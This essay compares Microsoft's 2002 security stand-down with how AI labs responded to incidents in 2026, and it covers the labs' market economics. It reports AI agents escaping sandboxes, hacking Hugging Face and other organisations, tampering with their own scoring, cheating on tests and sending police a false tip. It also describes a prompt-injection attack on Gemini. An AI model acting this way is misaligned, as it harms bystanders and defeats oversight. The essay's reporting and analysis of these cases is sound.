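# Whether frontier AI developers face a Trustworthy Computing moment

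## What Microsoft did in 2002 and what the comparison with AI labs claims

Trustworthy Computing was a company-wide programme that Microsoft began in January 2002 to make its software more secure. Bill Gates, then the company's chairman and chief software architect, announced it in a memo to all full-time employees. Within weeks the Windows division stopped writing new features and spent about two months looking for security flaws in its code. Over the following years Microsoft made a set of security tasks, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a permanent part of how it makes software.

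Some people in computer security think that frontier AI developers, or labs, are now in roughly the same position as Microsoft in 2001. These are the companies training the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether they could change in a similar way depends partly on what happened at Microsoft, which was more complicated than the usual story that one memo changed the company.

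### From a consulting team to a company-wide halt

Two years before the memo, Microsoft already had people working on vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make software do what its owner forbids. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes a central team that offered product groups security advice, training, tools and testing. In a collection Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, Michael Howard wrote that this approach worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Product teams kept asking the same basic questions, so he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

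Security staff also had little standing. In April 2001, Christopher Budd joined the team that handled reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. He recalled in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the team was part of the Windows Server marketing organisation and kept a list of product groups' excuses for not fixing flaws.

Then two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products in 2001. The first halt came that autumn and involved .NET, Microsoft's new platform for web services, rather than Windows. Microsoft was about to ship .NET when the .NET security team asked Howard to look at some flaws it had found. The flaws were striking enough that the group paused development, trained everyone and looked for more. Howard calls this the ".NET Security Stand Down". A stand-down is a planned stop to feature work so that a company can train its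 staff and review what they have built. In Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, dated it to November and December and said it involved between one and two thousand people.

Lipner's group asked the .NET team how they had done it and copied the method. "We couldn't think of anything better", he says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In December, before the memo went out, the group drew up a plan and a schedule for stopping Windows development, which senior managers approved.

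The memo began separately, in December, when Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and left him a copy of the book, which Gates read within days. Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer, then proposed that the company organise itself around security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates sent the memo on 15 January 2002, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. Gates wrote that computing should become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. People remember the memo for its rule that staff who "face a choice between adding features and resolving security issues" should choose security, at every stage of every product.

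Trustworthy Computing was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, according to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002). Cherry, an analyst who followed the company, still gave it better odds than the other two because it came from the top executive and was the first to cover every product group. The Register raised the possibility of "another PR smokescreen". *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) reported that most industry observers were sceptical, while ordinary users were rather more positive.

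Later accounts from insiders support Cherry's two reasons fairly well. Lipner told Stevenson that security work in every development group would not have happened without the initiative, and Budd wrote that the memo ended the resistance his team had been meeting. Both men had reason to speak well of the initiative, but they describe the same modest mechanism, in which people who already knew what needed doing got the authority to do it.

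### The two months and what they cost

In the last week of January, about four trainers taught secure coding to 8,500 people, filling a 950-seat room ten times. On 1 February everyone stopped development work. Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, reported that the suspension was planned to last one month, during which program managers would review their specifications, developers their code and testers their test plans.

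Teams began with threat models, working out how an attacker might target each part of the product and whether anything would stop the attack. A database tracked every file in Windows so that a named developer signed off on each one. Teams also turned off features that most users did not need and cut the privileges of others, so that any flaw they missed would be less useful to an attacker. In *Gates Memo*, an email to customers a year later, Gates wrote that threat analysis had found half of all the bugs identified in the push.

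They used the halt to search for vulnerabilities and plan the work, but the repairs took much longer. By the end of March, in Lipner's account, they had made a batch of design changes, found a number of vulnerabilities and started fixing them. They then returned to the normal development cycle and did much of the remaining work there.

Gates told customers in July 2002 that the stand-down had taken nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft expected and had cost more than $100 million (InternetNews, *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*). Lipner thought the $100 million was probably too low. He told Redmond Magazine, in *Microsoft Exec* (2002), that the effort took between 1,400 and 1,500 work years, which is about equal to 8,500 people working for two months. At $100 million, that is roughly $70,000 per work year, which is low for a software engineer plus overheads, so he was probably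 right.

Accounts differ slightly on the numbers. A later Microsoft article gives figures of more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks, and the ten weeks is about right if it includes the training. SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products had their own halts of one to two months between March and July.

### The part that lasted

A halt near the end of a product's development is a poor time to discover a design problem. Lipner made this point in 2002, when he said that the next version of Windows would probably still have a security push towards the end, but that threat modelling would come earlier, when it could change the design. The SDL, which grew out of this, is a mandatory set of security tasks for each stage of making software, from training staff to responding to incidents. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* calls it the most visible response to the memo.

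Nine days after the memo, two security specialists had proposed a way to judge it. Schneier and Shostack (2002), in *Results, Not Resolutions*, wrote that "the pronouncements and press releases don't mean a thing" and that only results count. They admitted that trustworthiness is hard to measure. So they listed changes that outsiders could check, for example:

- email programs that do not run scripts arriving in messages;
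- default installations with the fewest possible features;
- a one-year moratorium on changes to Microsoft's protocols for any reason except security;
- an independent body to assess the flaws that outside researchers find.

They also suggested that Microsoft publish its source code, and said they did not expect it to.

The programme was slow to produce results. Budd concedes that Slammer and Blaster, two worms of the next two years, did more damage than those of 2001. Results improved with later products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the number of reported vulnerabilities fell 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista and 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. These counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, though it would take a very large drop in interest to produce a 91% fall. The change in culture did not last indefinitely. In 2024 a US government review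 board found Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", and Martin and Bass, writing for Bloomberg News, were reminded of the crisis that led to the memo.

### How an AI model comes to behave as it does

Microsoft could ask developers to sign off on Windows file by file because people had written the files. Code Red exploited an error in a single line of code.

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, by contrast, is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the prediction. Engineers write the program that does the calculating and choose the training material, but they do not choose the weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. A training program then gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction with the words that actually follow, and adjusts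 the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The trained model may write good code, refuse to help with weapons, flatter its users or cheat on a test. These are learned behaviours, which nobody wrote as instructions. The developer cannot remove one by deleting a line of code, but can try to change it by retraining, which means training the existing model further.

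A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model that other software has connected to tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done.

The resemblance to old Microsoft products is easiest to see in AI agents. *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, published on Unmitigated Risk by a writer who worked on early versions of Internet Explorer, describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. Google's Gemini model stored the instructions in its memory. Later, when the user asked for a summary and said "thanks", the model opened the shutters in the user's home. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. Schneier and Shostack first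 asked Microsoft in 2002 to keep data strictly separate from code, but a language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text.

### What the comparison assumes

A Trustworthy Computing moment is a point at which a developer, under outside pressure, halts or delays product work for safety and then makes safety work a lasting condition of release. The Secure Windows Initiative does not qualify because it lasted for years without halting any product work. A pause would not qualify either if the developer then returned to its old practices. Kahn (2026) noted that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its AI training, in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, a newsletter that also covered the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test that July. Anthropic's pause is a halt of sorts, but whether it becomes a Trustworthy Computing moment depends on what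 the company requires of its models afterwards.

Anyone who expects AI labs to repeat what happened at Microsoft is assuming a chain of causes. A failure must be serious and public enough that managers cannot dismiss it. The company must be able to stop work without ruining itself or losing its market to a rival. Customers or governments must keep pressing after news coverage fades. The emergency effort must then become a process that staff follow on every product, and someone must have the authority to hold back a product that fails it. Finally, the people who stopped to look for defects must be able to remove them.

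Microsoft had all of this to some degree, though the .NET halt came before the memo and the worst worms came after the Windows halt. A lab could have most of it and still fail, because each part depends on the others. The repair looks like the weakest point of the comparison, given how models acquire their behaviour, but the process may not carry over cleanly either. *Building Trust* (2024) observes that successful software security efforts tend to consist of practices that a company can carry out more or less separately from building features. With AI, making a model more capable may directly change how safe it is, and making it safer may mean limiting its capability. Windows developers gave up time and some conveniences for security, whereas a lab might have to give up part of what it is selling.

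### Who has made the comparison

The loose version of the comparison is common. According to SC Media, a refrain at security conferences is that AI security today is what Windows security was in the 1990s. Aaron Turner, who was at Microsoft during the worm outbreaks, told Hardy and Young in *Lessons Learned from SQL Slammer to AI Agents* that many of the same mistakes are coming back as businesses adopt AI. Unmitigated Risk describes a cycle in which companies rush to ship, let security problems accumulate, suffer an incident that forces change, and then sell security as an advantage. It places AI agents at the second step, where security problems accumulate.

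Fewer writers bring in the memo. Kevin McDonald, a security executive, holds up Gates's rule to AI developers in The MSP Summit's *AI Security Crisis*, then undercuts the parallel by saying that AI is not static code that a company can test, harden and lock until the next update. That is only half right, since a released model's weights stay fixed until the developer changes them, but nobody can test more than a sliver of the inputs it will meet. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* mentions the memo in passing and draws a gloomier lesson: Microsoft never managed to fix Windows 95, and instead spent years moving its users to Windows NT. (NT is in fact the older of the two, but the long migration did happen.)

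Researchers have mostly adopted Microsoft's process without the halt, and none of the following examples proposes that a lab stop work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* recounts the full history, including Code Red and the two-month halt, and then proposes revising the SDL to cover attacks on machine-learning systems. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) adapts secure development to AI ethics, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses the SDL as a model for managing the most capable systems. Microsoft has also extended its own SDL to AI.

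Few people seem to have made the full claim in print, that a frontier lab might halt as Microsoft did and come out with a permanent process. Budd came close in 2012, when he hoped for similar memos from Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg. But he did not think a change at any single company could again reach nearly everyone, as Microsoft's did in 2002, when its security teams were protecting about 90% of the people on the internet.

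Gates has lately looked to lawmakers for a remedy. *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called leaving the AI industry to regulate itself "insane". In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he set out seven steps for lawmakers to take from January. He also dismissed the analogy between AI and personal computers as "totally misleading" in that letter, but he was talking about how fast and how deeply AI will change society, not how companies secure their products.

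## The failures that prompted action, in 2001 and in 2026

Code Red spread to roughly 360,000 computers in a single day in July 2001, and Nimda followed in September. Many victims were businesses that had paid for Microsoft's server software, so they could complain to the company and threaten to buy something else. The cause was hard to dispute because both worms got in through flaws in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft had already published fixes for the main flaws, but that mostly showed customers that they could not keep up. Nimda probably did more than Code Red to bring on the halt, because companies that had just cleaned up had to start again, and the research firm Gartner advised those hit by both worms to look at replacing Microsoft's web server.

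The AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage, and most of them happened during evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the filters that block hacking in the commercial version. They usually run the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

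On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were supposed to find hidden answers by exploiting flaws in software, but they looked for the answers on Hugging Face instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

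The trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May agents were using the same service to get internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. According to the technical report OpenAI published with its summary, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service down. Security staff closed the holes they had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

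Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test would also check their method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into another company gained them no points.

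The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for several of its other systems. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face shut the intruders out after two days, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company made the connection on 20 July and went public the next day. That was quick, but its staff had first seen agents on the internet eight weeks earlier. Axios reported the delay under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

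OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which graders score a model's work. The largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its August system would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in. It already had similar monitoring in July but had not applied it to these tests.

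### Claude outside its tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

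Anthropic published a fuller and more alarming account on 9 September. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

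The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. It had given agents a hacking challenge and deliberately left them with internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how a Mythos 5 agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, creating fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI made the incident public on 4 August.

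AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Anthropic first responded by calling for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August, the company had asked every outside organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of containment rules.

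The last of the main disclosures, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on 9 October. It covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, or evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

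One of those forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September.

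The police called the delay "unacceptable" and reminded Anthropic that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) put their words in its headline. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the developer or tester noticed | When the public learned of it |
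|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | 9 September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The public usually heard about a problem within two weeks of someone noticing it, but noticing took much longer, up to seven months for the January break-in. By contrast, people found out about Code Red without having to search old logs.

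### How the two sets of failures compare

The 2001 failures affected hundreds of thousands of machines, while the 2026 incidents reached only dozens of servers and a handful of organisations. The deleted records and the stolen Hugging Face data were real losses, but most of the alarm was about the harm the same behaviour could cause in a more capable model. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

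The people affected in 2026 also had less leverage over the companies responsible. A business that lost a week to Nimda could buy its next software from one of Microsoft's competitors. Hugging Face, the open-source maintainer and the Philadelphia police were bystanders, and cancelling any subscriptions they had would have made little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic. They could complain publicly or go to the authorities, but that kind of pressure is slower.

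The labs could also say, with some justification, that the product on sale had not failed. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked its three main incidents. Microsoft could not make this argument in 2001, because the worms attacked the software its customers were running. The argument is weaker for the police tip, which involved no hacking and came from a model Anthropic sells to businesses.

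The causes also differed. Code Red exploited the same error on every server it infected, and fixing that error blocked the worm. The agents behaved much less consistently. Some of those that found the message board wrote that hacking Hugging Face was clearly unethical and left. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript.

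Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing this, and that the models had been reckless. It looked for a single root cause in training but did not find one.

The companies' partial explanation, that training had rewarded cheating, is plausible. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training then reinforced them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 tasks it knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with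 its own scoring, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models did. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but it does not show how much they contributed to any particular incident. Anthropic does not claim that they were the only cause.

It is hard to judge from the headlines whether the failures have recurred. The main incidents all happened before August, and the later disclosures came largely from searches of old records, so they cannot show that the repairs failed. Tests on newer models are more informative. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Markovic, 2026) reported that AISI had seen similar attacks from a newer OpenAI model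 in simulated tests.

Anthropic is cautious about its 30% figure because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to take too much comfort from that. In its simulations for AISI, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The tendency has outlasted the July incidents, even if it has become less common in Anthropic's models.

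### What the companies stopped, and what they kept going

The labs reacted faster than Microsoft did. Microsoft's first halt, in .NET development, came about two months after Nimda, and Windows developers did not stop work until February 2002. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. It also briefly suspended its own hacking tests. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

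Neither company appears to have halted product work in response. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued throughout the pause, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company still expected to "ship great new models soon" and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI did slow the release of its next model, Astra, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the delay to Astra's hacking ability and says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

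The closest parallel to the 2002 Windows stand-down took place at Anthropic in April, before any of these incidents was public. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff checked the tasks, and it withdrew more than 10% of them until they were fixed.

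That counts against the idea that companies change only after a public crisis. Anthropic says it acted because its models had become attractive to attackers and its use of agents was outgrowing its defences. The account dates from 31 August, when the company had a strong incentive to show that it had taken security seriously all along, but the details are specific enough to be credible. Anthropic concedes that the push overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. At least one Claude model had already broken into a real organisation during one of them.

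The July incidents led both companies to fix that gap, though the fixes were fairly narrowly tailored to the most recent failure. Anthropic's August rules cut off internet access by default for hacking tests, but its other internal evaluations kept live access until October, after the police tip had come to light.

Outsiders were unsure how long the new caution would last. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause and argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. The article also listed the recent departures of OpenAI's head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams. At Microsoft, by contrast, the people who had asked for security work before the worms were still there to run it afterwards.

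## What a halt cost a monopolist and what it would cost a lab in a race

Microsoft stopped work on Windows for two months and lost very little. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused only parts of their work. One explanation is that a lab would lose far more from a full halt, because Microsoft had already won its main market and no lab has. This is simpler than supposing that managers at the labs care less about safety than Microsoft's managers came to care about security.

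### Why it paid to ship first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives caused at least as many security failures as bad technology did. His economic explanation of why companies ship software early starts from three features of the software business.

Software is often worth more to each user when more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Once developers expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first. That gave buyers a reason to choose a PC, and the extra buyers gave developers more reason to write for it. Software also costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, so companies that compete only on price push the price towards zero and never recover what they spent. Leaving is also expensive for customers, since they would have to replace everything else they bought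 to go with the product. Anderson cites a result from network economics that a company's customer base is worth what it would cost those customers, in total, to switch to a competitor.

Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm. An early company attracts users, the users attract developers, and the developers' products keep the users from leaving. A company that spends an extra six months on security may be too late to win the market. Anderson therefore thought the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was rational in many such markets, and that cynics were wrong to blame it on a moral failing in Bill Gates.

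Strict security would also have hurt Microsoft while it was still winning its market, by making work harder for the outside developers it needed to attract. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little security, and why application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT.

Once a company has won its market, its customers are locked in, so few will leave over a product that arrives a few months late. But lock-in doesn't give the company a reason to delay, since other people may still bear most of the cost of insecurity. Anderson's example is fraud at cash machines. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, so they protected their systems properly. British banks could leave the customer to prove the bank wrong, and they grew careless. Microsoft's dominance explains how it could halt development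 without losing many customers, but the worms and angry customers gave it a reason to.

### Three days of profit

In June 2001, about six months before the memo, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld a finding that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs and had broken the law to maintain it. The trial judge had put its share of that market above 95%, and above 80% even with Apple's computers included. The legal reasoning was close to Anderson's: buyers wanted the system with the most applications, and developers wrote for the system with the most buyers.

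The monopoly was very profitable. Microsoft (2002) reported revenue of $28.4 billion and operating income of $11.9 billion for the year to June 2002, which included the entire Windows halt. The company held $38.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Gates put the cost of the stand-down at $100 million, about 0.8% of that operating income. Microsoft was making about $33 million a day, so the halt cost it three days of profit. Even at $200,000 per work year, a generous guess for 2002, Lipner's 1,400 to 1,500 work years would have cost almost $300 million, or about nine days of profit. Operating income still rose slightly that year. Microsoft also wrote off $4.3 billion, more than forty times Gates's figure for the halt, on investments mainly in AT&T and in European cable and telecommunications companies.

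Those sums cover only staff time, and a late product also loses sales. Microsoft suspended work on Windows .NET Server, which Cherry described as the next scheduled version of Windows. The new desktop version, Windows XP, had gone on sale in October 2001, so the halt didn't delay anything that ordinary PC buyers were waiting for. The server product came out as Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, a year after the halt ended. The halt accounts for two months of the wait and the repairs that followed account for some of the rest, but Microsoft was also making other changes to the product, so it is hard to say how much of the wait was due to security.

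The halt delayed a product in the server market, where Microsoft's customers could most easily go elsewhere. Companies could run Unix or Linux, and the free web server Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's did. This competition makes it harder to attribute the halt to Microsoft's monopoly.

Microsoft could tolerate the halt partly because new versions of server software came out slowly. Windows 2000 was released in February 2000, and two months was about a twentieth of the time between it and the next version. Profits from Windows on PCs and from Office would also have covered the company's expenses even if the server product had sold badly. Competition may even have helped, because the risk of losing some customers gave Microsoft a reason to stop. It could fund the halt with revenue from customers who couldn't leave.

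### Markets that no lab has won

No lab has close to 95% of its market, though the shares vary a lot depending on what people count. Among consumers, ChatGPT is well ahead, but its share is falling. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported the drop below half in June. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

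*Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a very different estimate from Sensor Tower's, but they could both be right. Sensor Tower's shares match what you get by adding up each assistant's active users, so a person who opens Gemini once counts as much as one who uses ChatGPT every day. Graphite counted sessions across six chatbots, which gives more weight to frequent users.

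The business market is more volatile. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates each lab's share of what companies spend on APIs, which let a company's own software call a model. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports the estimates, which draw on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies. Over a year, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and the web page carrying the original report, *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), congratulates the company on going public, so Menlo's figure for Anthropic deserves some caution.

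Data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, show a closer contest. Among US businesses that pay through Ramp, Anthropic took the lead in May with a 41% share to OpenAI's 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining again by August.

Anderson's conditions hold only partly for frontier AI. Training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, but running it for customers also costs a significant amount, whereas copying Windows cost almost nothing. A model also doesn't become much more useful to one company when another company uses it. The biggest difference is in the cost of switching.

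Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile that draws on the company's filings, describes businesses that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, so a customer can leave by sending its requests elsewhere, without cancelling anything. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than its revenue for the previous three months.

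The same profile reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier and showed little sign of leaving. But Anthropic had some of the best models on sale at the time, so the figure is weak evidence of how patient the same customers would be with a lab that had fallen behind.

Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in only a year, which shows how quickly a lab can lose position. The loss may not have hurt Google much. Menlo estimates that total business spending on deploying AI grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, and if API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales still more than doubled. A lab that halts in such a market can lose share while its revenue rises. Market growth may now be offsetting less of such a loss, though. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found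 that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, which would compound to about 22% a year.

### What the labs can afford

One obvious objection is that the labs have plenty of money, which is largely true of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's results from an amended version of the prospectus for its share sale. Revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, even before it sold shares to the public in November. This is more than two years of revenue at that quarter's rate, whereas Microsoft in 2002 held about 16 months' worth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first version of the prospectus, notes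 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At that rate of $123 million a day, it would burn as much as Microsoft's entire stand-down cost in about 20 hours, or a day and a half after adjusting for inflation. OpenAI lost around $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026).

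| | Microsoft, year to June 2002 | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | OpenAI, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.4 billion | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result | $11.9 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |
| Result per dollar of revenue | 42 cents profit | 3 cents loss | $1.35 loss |

A two-month halt would not directly add much to these losses. Microsoft kept selling Windows in February and March 2002, and a lab could keep selling its existing models. It would pay its staff and rent its chips with or without a halt. A pause in training might even save money at first. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on computing capacity that it bought at short notice and high prices, about $5 billion of it by Sacra's account. Chips freed from training could serve customers instead, though some would be needed for testing and retraining,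 which would be the purpose of the halt.

But both companies have already spent, or promised to spend, money that they expect to earn from growth. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and the total due before 2031 is about $447.5 billion. Payments would therefore average roughly $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, while Anthropic's revenue at the September rate is $68 billion a year. The company can easily pay for a halt out of its savings, but it might struggle to pay for the computing if the halt slowed its growth for several years.

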